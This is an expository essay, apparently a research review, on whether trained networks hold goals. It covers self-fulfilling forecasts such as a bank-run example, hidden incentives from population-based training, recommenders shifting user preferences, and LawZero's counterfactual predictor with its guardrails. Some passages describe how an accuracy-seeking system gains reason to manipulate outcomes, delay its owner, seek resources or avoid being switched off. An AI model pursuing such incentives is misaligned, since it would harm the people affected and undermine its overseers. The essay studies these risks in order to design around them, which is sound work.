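Later theory has shown how this result can arise and how complicated the objective can be. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem if the data meet a certain condition. The learned optimizer recovers the true distribution only under a stronger condition. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025) shows that on a related kind of task, a linear transformer's computation is equivalent to gradient descent on two groups of objectives at once, and squared error is only one component of one group. A mathematician can thus describe a network as an optimizer even when no single, simple objective deserves to be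 called its goal. Von Oswald and colleagues say that much more work is needed outside their controlled setting.

### Choosing between kinds of explanation

Fitting a matrix is a choice within one family of hypotheses. In 2023, Yu Bai and colleagues asked whether a transformer could choose between methods. According to *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025), they found that a single transformer trained on a mixture of problems, such as linear and logistic regression with different amounts of noise, could use the examples in its prompt to choose a suitable method.

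D'Angelo and colleagues studied a simpler choice in more detail. In their sequences, each item depends on the item a fixed number of places back, and a network has to work out this number, called the lag, to predict the next item. The best prediction averages over the possible lags, weighting each by its posterior probability. They built a three-layer transformer by hand that does something similar but uses a different score. At each position, it calculates the probability that each lag gives to the item, divides by the total for all lags, and averages these shares over the sequence.

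The two criteria can disagree. Suppose each letter of an alphabet leads to the next letter with probability 0.6, to the one after that with 0.3, and to itself with 0.0001. The sequence is ABCDEFGHIJKK, and the lag is either 1 or 2, with equal priors. Each letter from C to the first K has probability 0.6 under lag 1 and 0.3 under lag 2. The last K has probability only 0.0001 under lag 1, but 0.6 under lag 2, because the letter two places earlier is J.

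| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the probability, C to the first K | 0.667 each | 0.333 each |
| Share of the probability, last K | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| Average share (the transformer's score) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Posterior under Bayes' rule | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The transformer's score favors lag 1 because it is an average, which a single very surprising letter can lower by only a limited amount. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities, so it nearly rules out lag 1. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that in certain cases their construction approaches the maximum-likelihood choice in long sequences. Transformers that they trained from scratch performed as well as the one they built and showed similar attention patterns, so training may find this imperfect criterion or one like it. Like the squared prior, it is a bad rule for weighing evidence in some cases, and it doesn't measure which letter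 would be good to see.

Some networks come much closer to Bayes' rule. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that transformers prefer the simpler of two hypotheses on regression problems where both fit the data. It offers a Bayesian explanation, in which a complex hypothesis spreads its probability over more possible datasets and so gives less to the one that occurs. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) measured this effect in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, on tasks where they could calculate the exact posterior.

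In one task, a function maps each number from 0 to 15 to a number in the same range. Half the time it adds a constant and wraps around after 15, which the researchers call a rotation, and half the time it is an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. If 3 maps to 7 and 5 maps to 9, both pairs fit "add 4". The chance of these two results is 1/16 for a random rotation and 1/240 for an arbitrary mapping, so the posterior for a rotation rises from 0.5 to 0.938. A third pair that fits "add 4" raises it to 0.995.

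Dalal and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.8 million weights to predict the next output. They compared the entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, with that of the exact Bayesian answer. The average difference was 0.12 bits on this task, but only about 0.01 bits when the structured functions were ones that undo themselves if applied twice. To test whether the ability depended on familiar symbols, they relabeled the numbers at random in each sequence and supplied a key to their order. The network failed the relabeled task with rotations, where the average difference rose to 1.28 bits, and making it 112 times larger didn't help. It still recognized functions that undo themselves, since seeing that A goes to B and B to A takes no arithmetic.

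The network had learned to recognize certain kinds of structure, and to weigh them almost perfectly when the input made them easy to compute. But an ideal Bayesian would give equivalent answers whatever the labels, so this failure shows that the network hadn't learned a general criterion it could apply to any hypothesis described to it. Millidge's idea of amortized inference fits this result better than a general-purpose search does. The result also shows that a network can come very close to Bayes' rule without treating all relabelings alike.

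Large language models reacted to the evidence in roughly the right way, but their calibration error was about 55 times that of the purpose-trained network. Dalal and colleagues treat this figure as a rough indication because they could see only the models' five most probable outputs, or small samples. Li and colleagues found that the same tosses carry different weight when written differently. Together, these results make a single fixed criterion in today's language models less likely, but they don't rule one out.

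### A score about who wins

A chess program's score is about outcomes, unlike a criterion that ranks explanations. AlphaZero combines a search that people wrote with a trained network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. The search examines tens of thousands of positions before it chooses a move. If someone reversed the sign of the estimate, the same search would look for moves that lose. Reversing a criterion that ranks explanations would produce worse explanations, but it would not make the system pursue a particular outcome.

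The harder question is whether the network has learned a search of its own. The 2022 post tentatively predicts that it hasn't, because the network is trained to imitate the results of a search and so might fail in similar ways to a search without containing one. Researchers have trained probes on AlphaZero's intermediate layers that can predict concepts chess players use, such as whether the king is safe. As NicholasKees and janus point out, such a probe may be picking up something correlated with king safety, such as the number of pieces left on the board. Even if the network does represent king safety, the probe doesn't show how the network uses that information or whether it compares future positions by it.

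### Altering the score

To distinguish between the views, researchers could locate the quantity that ranks hypotheses, change it, and see whether the system only chooses a different explanation or also tries to bring about different outcomes.

This is simple in very small networks. In the formula for the mint's coins, doubling one constant is enough. In the one-layer network of von Oswald and colleagues, reversing the sign of the step size makes the network increase the error instead of reducing it. It then predicts −4 instead of 4 after 1, 2, 4, and 4 instead of −4 after −1, −2, −4. The altered network predicts badly, but it doesn't favor high or low numbers.

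Locating the score in a larger network is much harder. Removing parts of the network is one way to begin. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes small transformers that closely track exact posteriors. When researchers removed attention heads one at a time, one head in the first layer mattered far more than any other, while many later heads were partly redundant. According to the paper, this head sets up the space of hypotheses and later layers eliminate hypotheses from it. Removing the head shows that the network needs it, but not that it holds a score. Redundancy also makes a score harder to find, because changing one copy may have no effect if another copy takes over.

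*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) warns against reading attention weights as posteriors, even though both are positive numbers that add up to one. Attention computes its weights by comparing representations of different positions, and a weight's influence on the prediction also depends on the information it multiplies and on later layers. The paper also notes that the effect of a posterior on a forecast depends on how much the hypotheses disagree. In the coin case, moving 0.1 of probability from "0.8 heads" to "fair" lowers the forecast probability of heads by 0.03. If both hypotheses made the same forecast, the change would have no visible effect, so an experimenter needs hypotheses that make different forecasts.

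Changing a score without damaging the network's other abilities is also difficult. NicholasKees and janus ask whether one could make a network believe that 2 + 2 = 5 without destroying its ability to do arithmetic. Experimenters would need to check that the altered network can still do unrelated tasks. If the critics are right about most networks, no single change will shift the ranking consistently. Researchers would need different edits for different inputs, or their edits would damage other abilities. But failing to find a single change that works wouldn't prove the critics right, because the network might hold the score in a form that the method can't detect.

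Even if the edit works, a change in outcomes doesn't show that the edit changed a preference, because a change in belief can also change outcomes. In the earlier example, a player can keep the original coin or exchange it for one that lands heads 60% of the time. Experimenters can tell a belief from a preference by paying the player for heads in some trials and for tails in others.

| | Paid a dollar for heads | Paid a dollar for tails |
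|---|---|---|
| Unaltered player (forecast 0.630) | Keeps the coin | Exchanges it |
| Score altered to square the prior (forecast 0.523) | Exchanges it | Keeps the coin |
| Player altered to value heads at two extra dollars (forecast 0.630) | Keeps the coin | Keeps the coin |

Altering the score for hypotheses reverses both choices, since the player still wants the dollar but has changed its mind about the coin. Adding a preference for heads changes only the choice when tails pays, so the player keeps the coin whichever result pays. Asking the player whether the coin is fair also distinguishes the two changes, because squaring the prior changes its answer and adding a preference for heads doesn't.

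A network that only publishes forecasts cannot win a dollar, so the experimenters would have to vary what its forecasts cause. Suppose an operator uses a magnet to make the coin land heads 80% of the time whenever the forecast is above 0.6, and leaves the coin fair otherwise. Squaring the prior lowers the forecast from 0.630 to 0.523, which switches the magnet off. This changes the outcome, though the network may only have weighed old tosses badly. The experimenters could then switch the magnet on for forecasts below 0.6 instead, and let the network learn this. A network that only ranks explanations of the old tosses would still forecast 0.523, and the coin would start landing mostly heads. A network that steered toward tails would raise its forecast above 0.6 to keep the magnet off. If the experimenters then changed that network's score to favor heads, it would lower its forecast again.

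## When a preference for accuracy gives a reason to change the world

When forecasts affect the events they describe, a network can become more accurate by making the world easier to predict. A preference for accuracy may therefore be less safe than it seems, even though, unlike a preference for tails, it doesn't favor either outcome of a coin toss. The four views differ on whether valuing accuracy amounts to preferring a predictable world.

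### A forecast that can cause a bank run

Suppose an institute publishes the probability that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, it frightens the depositors, and a run has probability 0.98. If the forecast is lower, a run has probability 0.30. Two forecasts, 0.98 and 0.30, are calibrated, meaning that runs happen as often as the forecast implies.

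The forecasts 0.98 and 0.30 differ in expected accuracy. A calibrated forecast p has an expected log loss of −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.098 nats for 0.98 and 0.611 nats for 0.30 (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). A system that chooses its forecast by the accuracy it will achieve therefore publishes 0.98. Compared with publishing 0.30, this lowers its expected loss by 0.513 nats and makes a bank run more than three times as likely, although its score has no term for bank runs.

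A criterion that scores explanations against a fixed record, like the archive system's, gives no reason to prefer either forecast. Suppose the record holds 100 past forecasts, and runs followed 49 of the 50 forecasts that were 0.5 or more and 15 of the 50 that were lower. One hypothesis is that depositors respond to forecasts as just described. Another is that they ignore forecasts and run with probability 0.64 every time. The record is about ten trillion times more likely under the first hypothesis. A network that ranks hypotheses this way can learn what each forecast would cause, but its scores don't depend on which forecast the institute publishes next.

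Computer scientists call this performative prediction, after a 2020 paper of that name by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. The paper distinguishes two standards for a forecast. A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best forecast of the events that follow its own publication. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would have a lower loss when each is scored on the events that would follow its own publication. Forecasts of 0.98 and 0.30 are both stable, but only 0.98 is optimal. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that the problem is old. Sociologists know it as the self-fulfilling prophecy and economists as reflexivity.

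Someone who values accuracy could adopt either standard. Log loss favors reporting the true probability of a run, but this property only ranks forecasts of the same event and doesn't determine whether a likely run is better than an unlikely one. Suppose we add a penalty of k nats whenever a run happens, whatever the forecast was. If forecasts have no effect on runs, the penalty raises every forecast's expected loss by the same amount, so the best forecast stays the same. Training on a fixed record with the penalty would therefore produce the same network as training without it. But forecasts do affect runs at the institute's bank, so the expected losses become 0.098 + 0.98k for a forecast of 0.98 and 0.611 + 0.30k for a forecast of 0.30. The forecast of 0.30 is better once k is above 0.754.

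So two losses can give the same best forecast on every ordinary forecasting problem but different answers about whether to cause a run. No charge added to the loss can make all possible worlds score equally. If a scoring rule makes the true probability the only best forecast, then its lowest expected loss, plotted against that probability, is a curve with no straight sections, and adding a charge for one outcome can tilt the curve but can't flatten it. A system that uses such a loss to compare worlds will therefore rank some above others, so a forecaster can be neutral only if its process never makes that comparison.

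### Beliefs that change the facts

Philosophers have studied the same problem for people's beliefs instead of published forecasts. Epistemic decision theory evaluates beliefs the way ordinary decision theory evaluates acts, with accuracy as the only value. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves asks what the theory implies when the facts depend on the belief.

In one of her cases, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence (degree of belief) that he will succeed. Every credence is therefore calibrated, but some are more accurate than others. A credence of 0.5 has an expected log loss of 0.693, a credence of 0.9 has 0.325, and a credence of 0 or 1 has 0. If Bob cared only about accuracy, he would make himself certain, and he wouldn't care whether he was certain of landing safely or of falling.

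In another case, Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse nearby, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. Suppose that squared error measures her inaccuracy. If she believes what she sees, she is right about the first child, but each of the others comes out with probability 1/2, which gives her an expected total error of 2.5. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, that belief has an error of 1, but all ten children come out, as she can predict, so her total error is 1. She is therefore more accurate overall if she denies what she sees.

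Log loss rules out complete denial, because certainty in a falsehood gives an infinite loss, but it still favors near-denial. The best credence that the visible child is there is about 0.055, which gives a total expected loss of 4.16, against 6.93 for believing what she sees. A forecaster scored on its total accuracy could make the same trade by giving one wrong answer that makes ten other questions easy. A forecaster that had to make each answer as accurate as possible on its own would never make this trade.

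Greaves concludes that one version of causal decision theory, which judges options by what they would cause, gives the intuitively right verdict in most of her cases. She finds no epistemic decision theory that does so in Emily's case. She attributes this to a difference between what we ordinarily mean by rational belief and whatever produces the most accuracy.

### Discovering truths and creating them

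The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr (2025), in *Interventions in inquiry*, argues against the view that the best act of inquiry is the one that maximizes the expected accuracy of the inquirer's later beliefs. Suppose a biologist finds an isolated ecosystem that will change in unpredictable ways. She can observe it and remain uncertain about much of it, or she can burn it to ash, which would make its future easy to predict. On that view she ought to burn it, but Carr holds that no norm of inquiry requires this.

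In another of her examples, an inquirer wants to know the chance of drawing a blue ball from an urn. He can watch some draws, or he can dye every ball blue. If all chances are equally likely at the start, watching ten draws leaves an expected squared error of 1/72 in his estimate. Watching more draws reduces the expected error but never to zero, while dyeing every ball blue reduces it to zero at once.

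Carr considers several defenses of the view she opposes. One is that burning the ecosystem destroys the chance to learn how it would have developed. She replies that one can adjust the example so that people would never have learned most of this anyway, and the gain in accuracy about the ash outweighs the loss. Another defense is that arson isn't an act of inquiry. She doubts that acts of inquiry form a distinct class, because almost everything people do gives them evidence. Eating tacos, for example, gives evidence about whether the salsa has gone bad.

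Her diagnosis uses direction of fit. Accuracy measures how well beliefs match the world, and a person can improve the match by changing either the beliefs or the world. She thinks inquiry aims at discovering truths, and that creating them doesn't serve that aim. She describes, but doesn't endorse, a rule that would capture this difference, on which accuracy about a proposition has value for inquiry only if the inquirer's available choices can't affect the proposition's chance of being true. Under this rule, learning that a ball from the urn is blue after dyeing it has no value for inquiry, but learning whether it would have been blue without the dye does.

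Dependency hypotheses state what would follow from each available act, and they pass Carr's test because the inquirer's choice doesn't change them. One example is "A run has probability 0.98 if the forecast is 0.5 or more, and 0.30 otherwise." The institute's choice of forecast can decide whether a run is likely, but it doesn't change how depositors would respond to each possible forecast. A network that ranks hypotheses about depositors against past data is therefore scoring the kind of proposition that Carr's rule would keep.

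The rule doesn't forbid experiments. According to *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief*, an undated manuscript, a biologist may add a new species to the ecosystem to learn what happens when it arrives, because the biologist doesn't choose the answer by adding it. But dyeing the balls teaches the inquirer nothing, because they already knew what the dye would do.

Carr acknowledges a drawback of the rule. Under it, someone who wants to know where some birds will spend next January, and who could lure them into a sanctuary, gains nothing of value by learning where they will be. Only learning where they would go if left alone, and where they would go if lured, has value. The rule also fits beliefs badly, since people's beliefs about things they control should still be consistent with one another. For beliefs, Carr has proposed evaluating a set of credences as an abstract object, apart from the effects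 of anyone's holding it. This resembles training on past data, which scores a forecast against an outcome that the forecast can't have caused.

These arguments concern what good inquirers should do. Even if Carr is right, a network trained on how accurate its forecasts turn out to be could learn to change the world to make them accurate, because training would reward it for doing so. Her distinction does show why the reassurance that a network "only seeks the truth" is ambiguous.

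### The dark room

In neuroscience, the ambiguity appears as an objection to theories on which the brain works to reduce its prediction errors. An animal that did only this should stay in the dark, quiet room that Levine describes. Karl Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on what the animal's own model leads it to expect. An animal whose body and history fit it for feeding and moving about expects to do both, and would find starving in the dark very surprising.

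Suppose an animal's model assigns a probability of 0.99 to being fed at any time. Once the animal is hungry in the dark room, its surprise is −ln 0.01, or 4.61 nats. If foraging would keep it fed 90% of the time, its average surprise outside would be 0.47 nats, so leaving would reduce its surprise.

The reply depends on the animal's expectation staying fixed. If the animal learned to expect hunger, hunger would stop surprising it, and the dark room would look attractive again. An expectation that an animal keeps while changing its circumstances to match functions as a preference. The reply may therefore be right about animals without helping anyone who wants a forecaster with no preferences.

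In the bank example, suppose a system has a fixed expectation that runs have probability 0.02, and it chooses which forecast to publish to minimize its expected surprise. Publishing 0.98 leads to an expected surprise of 3.83 nats and publishing 0.30 leads to 1.19, so it publishes 0.30. It chooses the forecast that makes a run less likely only because its fixed expectation acts as a preference against runs. If it instead revised its expectation to fit whatever forecast it was about to publish, it would choose 0.98. In both cases it is choosing among futures, which a neutral forecaster has to avoid.

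### What training in small steps would do

A system that calculated all this would need to know how depositors react to its forecasts. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a machine learns to predict by reducing its errors, and people spend much of the story arguing over whether it will learn to manipulate the world. One argument that it won't is that training only moves the machine toward the answer that turned out to be right, regardless of what a different answer would have led to. An argument for concern is that training will reinforce a self-fulfilling prophecy like any other correct answer.

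Both arguments are partly right about the bank. Suppose the machine makes forecasts for many such banks and, after each outcome, moves its forecast slightly toward 1 if there was a run and slightly toward 0 if there wasn't. If the forecast starts at 0.40, runs happen 30% of the time and it drifts down to 0.30. If it starts at 0.60, runs happen 98% of the time and it drifts up to 0.98. Depending on the starting forecast, training can thus lead to a forecast that causes runs, but a machine that has settled at 0.30 won't move to 0.98 to be more accurate.

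The mathematics separates these effects. Let f(r) be the probability of the event when the published forecast is r, and suppose f changes smoothly. The expected log loss is −f(r) ln r − (1 − f(r)) ln(1 − r), and its slope is

(r − f(r)) / (r(1 − r)) + f′(r) ln((1 − r)/r)

Ordinary training treats the outcome as given, so it follows only the first term, which is zero when the forecast equals the probability that results from publishing it. The other term, the influence term, represents the accuracy to be gained by changing the world. It contains f′(r), which measures how strongly the forecast influences the event. Bob at the chasm is an extreme case, because his chance of success equals his credence. The first term is therefore zero at every credence, and ordinary training would on average leave his credence unchanged. The influence term pushes credences above 0.5 toward 1 and credences below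 0.5 toward 0.

Any part of a training process that responds to the influence term can bring back the incentive, even if the loss function stays the same. In 2020, three researchers tested how easily this happens.

### An experiment on hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their performance by changing the data they receive. The abstract of a 2019 talk at the University of Cambridge, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, describes a machine that predicts when someone wants coffee. It learns that they want it in the morning, and then wakes them up when they try to sleep in.

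Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if a behavior would improve performance, and hidden if the learner wouldn't acquire that behavior more often than by chance, however much capacity and training it had. They designed very simple tasks, called unit tests, in which a learner that can detect the incentive should act on it.

In one task, the learner predicts two numbers, A and B, at each step and receives no input. A is always random noise around zero with variance 1. B is noise around zero in one state of the task and exactly zero in the other, quiet state. If the learner's prediction for A is above 0.5, the task will be in the quiet state at the next step. The best predictions for the present step are always zero and zero. If B's noise also has variance 1, a learner that always predicts zeros has an expected squared error of 2 per step, summed over both numbers. A learner that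 predicts slightly more than 0.5 for A adds about 0.25 to its error on A but has no error on B, for a total of about 1.25. It does better only because its worse prediction at the present step makes the next step easier to predict.

Gradient descent alone passed the test. At each step it pulls the prediction for A toward the value A just took, which averages zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning a learner's settings, and used it to tune the learning rate. Several learners train side by side, and at regular intervals the worst 20% become copies of the best 20%, weights included, before the program randomly varies the settings. The researchers ranked learners only by their loss on the last step of each interval. This was enough to produce high rates of failure, although they hadn't changed the loss.

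This happens because a learner's predictions change slowly. A learner that predicts more than 0.5 for A on the last step probably did so on the previous step too, so it is probably in the quiet state when the program compares learners. It therefore tends to look better than the others, and the program copies it. Comparing the learners more often made failure more frequent, because copying had more chances to outweigh gradient descent.

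Another test is a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the present round but loses a whole point in the next. Always cooperating averages 0 per round, and always defecting averages −0.5. The researchers set the agents to value only the present reward, so an agent that behaves as intended should defect. Agents trained by a standard policy-gradient method defected, but adding population-based training led them to cooperate with their future selves.

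Q-learning, which estimates the reward that each action brings, sometimes failed this test even without an outer loop. An agent that has been cooperating for a while has seen cooperation mostly in rounds that followed cooperation. Those rounds bring higher rewards, so the agent overestimates how much cooperating adds to its immediate reward. It places no weight on later rewards, but its estimates mix the effect of an action with the circumstances in which it usually took that action. Scoring only the present answer is therefore not enough to make a system myopic, because the learning method also matters.

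The researchers also simulated a system that recommends content to users. Recommenders tuned by population-based training changed users' interests earlier, faster and further than the others. At the same level of performance, they also changed the user base more.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. Each learner moves to a different copy of the task at every step, and there are more copies than steps between comparisons. A learner that predicts more than 0.5 for A still incurs the 0.25 penalty, but another learner gets the quiet state. Swapping removed the problem in both unit tests but didn't work well in the recommendation experiments, so it may not help much in more realistic settings.

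The tasks are tiny, and the researchers built each one so that influencing the data would be advantageous. The experiments show that an incentive can reappear when someone changes an apparently unrelated part of training, but they don't show how often this happens in practice, and they don't show a network acquiring a goal. The learner that fails the prediction test consists of two numbers, one above 0.5, and has no representation of the quiet state. If anything is selecting for an easier world, it is the copying procedure. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that a frozen network may not be an agent even when the process that created it is one.

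In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues propose a different remedy. They use past data to estimate how a recommender would change users' preferences, and penalize changes that its designers consider unsafe. This gives the system an incentive about users' preferences, whereas Krueger and colleagues wanted to remove one. Krueger and colleagues note that having no incentive to change people's preferences differs from having an incentive to preserve them, and is often better, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

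### Asking what each answer would cause

LawZero faces this problem directly, because people will act on the Predictor's answers. Fornasiere and colleagues write that an estimator that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, while one that takes its influence into account may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling answers. They propose asking it only counterfactual questions. The developers ask what the probability of a run would be if the system were to output q, for different values of q, instead of asking directly for the probability of a run.

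Bengio and colleagues make this precise by treating the published forecast as an intervention, a value set from outside. Supposing that the forecast is 0.98 may change the Predictor's estimates of later events but must not change its estimates of earlier ones. Learning that an institute has published 0.98, by contrast, would be evidence that the bank was already in trouble. For the bank in the example, the Predictor should give 0.98 for every q of 0.5 or more and 0.30 for every lower q. It evaluates each q separately and doesn't decide what to publish.

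That decision belongs to the code around the Predictor, which looks for a forecast that the Predictor would still endorse after taking its publication into account:

q = the Predictor's probability of a run, given that the system publishes q

Both 0.30 and 0.98 satisfy this equation. Bengio and colleagues require the code to choose between such forecasts by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lower predicted probability of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues mention picking the forecast that is least committal about the future, a rule that ignores consequences. Either rule gives 0.30 here. A rule that picked the forecast with the higher expected accuracy would give 0.98, and would reintroduce through the code the incentive that the developers had removed from the Predictor.

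A forecaster that ignores the consequences of its forecasts can still cause bad ones. Suppose that publishing a forecast of 0.5 or more makes a run happen with probability 0.55, and that publishing a lower forecast makes it happen with probability 0.02. Forecasts of 0.55 and 0.02 would both be accurate once published. The 0.55 forecast is less committal, but publishing it makes a run more than 27 times as likely as publishing 0.02 would. To rule it out on those grounds, someone has to decide that a run is bad and write that into the rules for choosing forecasts.

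In other cases no forecast is consistent. For example, a high forecast might lead the government to guarantee deposits, so that the probability of a run is 0.30 after a forecast of 0.5 or more and 0.98 after a lower one. Bengio and colleagues would then have the code choose the forecast closest to the probability that results from it. Here that is 0.5, which is 0.20 too high.

There may also be more than one consistent forecast. For example, the marker's chance of moving right along the line equals the published forecast for any forecast from 0.25 to 0.75. If the code always published the highest consistent forecast, the marker would move right three times out of four and end up about 50 steps to the right of its starting point after 100 turns, even though every forecast was accurate. An auditor therefore has to consider what a rule for choosing forecasts does over many forecasts as well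 as in a single case.

The code's check for harm, the guardrail, measures how much releasing a forecast changes the log odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), compared with staying silent. If a run has probability 0.30 when the institute says nothing, publishing 0.98 raises the log odds from −0.85 to 3.89, a change of 4.74, and a guardrail with any reasonable threshold would withhold the forecast. But suppose the institute publishes every month and depositors would take its silence as a bad sign, so that a run has probability 0.98 either way. The change is then zero, and the guardrail allows the forecast. Bengio and colleagues say that their framework assumes silence is the cautious option and that other cases need separate analysis.

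The arrangement depends on the Predictor answering the counterfactual questions correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. The 100 past forecasts fit two hypotheses equally well. One is that high forecasts cause runs. The other is that forecasts have no effect, but forecasters could tell weak banks from sound ones and gave high forecasts only to the weak ones, which suffered runs 98% of the time whatever anyone published. The two hypotheses lead to different predictions about what would happen if the institute gave a low forecast to a bank that looked weak.

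Suppose the Predictor assigns the two hypotheses equal probability. Given a low forecast about a weak-looking bank, it averages 0.30 and 0.98 and puts the probability of a run at 0.64. No low forecast is therefore consistent, and the only consistent forecast is 0.98. If the code publishes it and forecasts do cause runs, the bank fails because of a forecast that followed correctly from the evidence. The guardrail might block publication, since the Predictor would put the probability of a run at 0.64 if the institute stayed silent, and publishing would raise the log odds by 3.3.

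More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between the hypotheses. Randomly choosing which forecasts to publish would, but nobody should run that experiment on banks. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial opportunities for forecasts to influence events and adding the results to the training data. They leave open the empirical question of whether a Predictor trained on these toy cases would be right about depositors.

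Selection is harder to control outside the laboratory, because consequence invariance constrains LawZero's developers but not the people who use forecasts. If one institute publishes 0.98 for banks like this and another publishes 0.30, the first will have the better record, by 0.513 nats per forecast, and clients who compare records will tend to keep the first and drop the second. The clients would then be doing what population-based training did in the experiment, though nobody designed the process.

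## Evidence gathering, agents inside hypotheses, and reuse by a planner

A forecaster can also legitimately become more accurate by collecting more evidence. For example, after ten tosses of a coin from the mint, it can toss the coin again to help find out whether it is bent. But a system that decides when to toss is choosing actions as well as ranking explanations, and so is a system that chooses which document to open or how long to keep computing. If such a system has a goal, the goal may lie in the scoring criterion or in another part that uses the criterion.

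### A network that learns what to ask

In *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2026) trained transformers to gather evidence. In pure exploration, a learner picks queries one at a time, sees each result, and finally names the hypothesis it thinks is correct, much as a librarian asks a few questions to work out which book a reader wants. The system has two networks. The inference network reads the record of queries and results and gives each hypothesis a probability. Its training is much like that of prior-data fitted networks, so its best possible output is the posterior. The query network, trained by reinforcement learning, reads the same record and picks the next query.

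The query network's reward depends on the inference network's output. In one version of the task, the number of queries is fixed, and the reward is the highest probability that the inference network gives any hypothesis at the end. In the other version the system decides when to stop. Each query costs one point, and stopping earns

λ × (the highest posterior probability of any hypothesis)

Training raises the multiplier λ when the final answers are right less often than a target rate (90% in the experiments) and lowers it when they are right more often. Russo and colleagues prove that with exact posteriors, maximizing these rewards gives the best possible strategy for each version of the task, so the reward follows from the task rather than from a designer's guess.

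For the coin, the highest posterior is the chance that the best guess is right. After eight heads in ten tosses, the best guess is "fair", which has probability 0.567. The table shows what a system would gain by committing to a given number of further tosses if λ were 100.

| Further tosses | Chance that the best guess is right | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.567 | 56.7 |
| 1 | 0.630 | 62.0 |
| 10 | 0.850 | 75.0 |
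| 40 | 0.981 | 58.1 |

The reward is the same for certainty that the coin is bent as for certainty that it is fair. But it ranks ten more tosses above stopping now, and without the penalty for each toss it would rank forty above ten. The query network therefore has something like a goal, in the sense of a preference among outcomes, about how much evidence the system will have. The inference network has no such goal, since it would give the same probabilities for the same record even if the query network were trained on a different reward.

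The experiments show that training can produce good query strategies without anyone writing them down. In one task, the system had to find a hidden number, and each guess revealed only whether the number was higher or lower. With 256 possible numbers, it was right on all 100 test problems. It averaged 6.6 guesses and never needed more than eight, which is the worst case when each guess halves the remaining options. In another task, the system chose among slot machines with fixed payouts and learned to try each machine once. In a harder version, one machine's average payout revealed which other machine was best, through a code the system had to learn. The system used that machine and needed close to the theoretical minimum number of pulls.

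The researchers also hid images of handwritten digits behind 36 patches and let the system uncover up to 12. A classifier trained on whole images then identified the digit correctly 91% of the time with the learned strategy, 66% with a method called Deep CMAB, and 25% with random choice. The learned strategy uncovered about ten patches and Deep CMAB about eight, so seeing more may explain part of the learned strategy's lead. But the learned strategy also chose different patches for different digits far more often than the other methods did, which suggests that it adapted to what it had already seen.

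All of these tasks have a finite list of hypotheses, and Russo and colleagues leave real experiments, such as choosing proteins to test in a laboratory, for later work. The tasks are also safe in a way that real experiments may not be, because the correct answer is set before the first query and no query can change it. A query that could force the answer, such as dyeing every ball in the urn blue, would immediately earn the full reward for certainty.

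The query network is also rewarded for the inference network's confidence, which may be misplaced. For example, if the inference network squares its priors, then after eight heads in ten tosses it gives "fair" a probability of 0.922, and "fair" would stay in the lead whichever way the next toss landed. A query network that looked one toss ahead would therefore assign no value to another toss, and would stop with an answer that is right only 56.7% of the time. Training on known answers should correct such an error on the tasks it covers, and a shortfall in accuracy also raises λ. Outside those tasks, errors in how the system weighs evidence would also distort its search for evidence.

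### Why accuracy makes resources useful

Suppose the coin's owner wants it back now. With λ at 100, ten more tosses are worth 18.3 points, and the reward has no penalty for keeping the owner waiting. A system that could delay the owner would score higher by doing so, although its reward has no term for coins or owners. Extra computing time, money for experiments and not being switched off would be valuable for the same reason. Researchers call such aims instrumental because a system pursues them as a means to something else. Bengio and colleagues raise this objection to their own design, noting that capable systems with lasting goals tend to seek resources and self-preservation, even when the goal is accurate prediction.

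The networks in the experiments couldn't do anything of this kind, since their only actions were queries. The penalty for each query also limits how much evidence is worth gathering, and the reward is lower at 40 tosses than at ten. But such a penalty covers only what the designer includes in it, so the designer would have to anticipate every other burden the system might place on people.

Ranking explanations of a fixed record creates no incentive to acquire resources, since a hypothesis about ten tosses doesn't score higher because an eleventh is coming. Resources become useful when something compares futures in which the system has different amounts of evidence, as the query network does in the system of Russo and colleagues.

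### Judging a tool by the predictive objective

LawZero wants the Scientist AI to be able to search databases and run calculations without acquiring such a goal. Bengio and colleagues allow a tool call only if it reduces the approximation error on the current query, which is the gap between the Predictor's answer and the correct posterior. The Predictor may use the result only as information to condition on. If a learned component selects the tools, it must be scored only on how much the calls improve the Predictor's training objective, not on their effects on the world. Any new document must first go through contextualization, like the training data.

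This differs from a reward for certainty. If the squared-prior network calls a calculator and corrects its answer from 0.922 to 0.567, it becomes less certain but more accurate. That call is a success under LawZero's measure, but it would be a loss under the reward of Russo and colleagues because the highest probability falls by 0.355. A system governed by LawZero's measure therefore has no reason to prefer a calculator just because it makes the system more certain.

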